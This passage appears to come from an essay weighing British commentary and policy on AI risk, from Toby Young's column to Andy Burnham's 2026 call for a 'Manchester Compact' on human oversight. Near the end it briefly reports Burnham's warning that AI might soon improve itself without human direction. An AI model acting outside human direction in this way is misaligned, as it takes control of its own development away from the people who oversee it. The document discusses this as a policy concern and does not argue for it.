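By 2026 a single language model could write software, draft contracts and tutor children, so "domain-specific" was already a poor description. Young's point about motives can also support the warnings, because Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has issued similar ones even though he sells the technology. The claim about incentives fails for the largest risks, because a company can lose no more than it is worth, however much damage it does to everyone else. Young is more convincing when he says that heavy regulation favours big companies that can afford compliance departments, a danger that Martin also raised.

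The New World's *AI isn't a threat, says noted science expert Toby Young* mocked the column. Clark shares Young's impatience with climate campaigners, but that is not evidence that he agrees with Young about AI. Around September 2026, The Spectator Australia published a piece that took the threat more seriously, comparing London to the city in February 2020, just before the pandemic. Its author argued that if the people who built AI put the odds of catastrophe at one in four, newspapers should give the risk at least as much space as a three-week heatwave.

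In its leading article *How to fight the AI revolution* (2026), The Spectator Australia called AI the most consequential technology since the splitting of the atom, but saw more risk in the people using the models than in the models themselves. It also warned of a "white-collar wipeout", though Clark had dismissed talk of a jobs bloodbath a few months earlier.

### British policy after Bletchley

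The AI Safety Institute survived the change of government in 2024 and is now called the AI Security Institute. Sunak still favours voluntary testing. He told Olson (2025) in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate." His reason was that companies such as OpenAI were working well with the London researchers who tested their models. Olson thinks his view has softened considerably. His tone has, but he already opposed rushing to regulate in 2023. The companies' cooperation so far is encouraging, though it doesn't show what they would do if a bad test result threatened an important launch.

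By the time the summit series reached New Delhi in February 2026, the event was called the AI Impact Summit. Sunak gave a keynote there entitled "AI Will Improve Your Life". In *AI will not save us*, O'Reilly (2026) suggested that his enthusiasm was related to his new job.

At home, Keir Starmer's Labour government concentrated on growth, with an AI Opportunities Action Plan and designated "AI Growth Zones". Clark attacked the plan that February over the shortage of electricity and didn't discuss safety. Two months later OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a multibillion-pound project that included a large data centre in north-east England. *Soaring energy costs are killing Britain's AI ambitions* (Newport, 2026) reports that the company blamed a difficult regulatory environment and, above all, energy costs. This supports Clark's view that energy would hold the plan back, though he had written mostly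 about the quantity of power rather than its price.

Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, returned to Sunak's theme on 30 November 2026. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

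Andrew Orlowski replied in spiked's *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026). A line above the article accused Burnham of trying to save the world from "a killer AI that doesn't exist". Burnham was describing a danger he thinks is approaching, so its absence today does little to rebut him. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a British AI bill. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come first.
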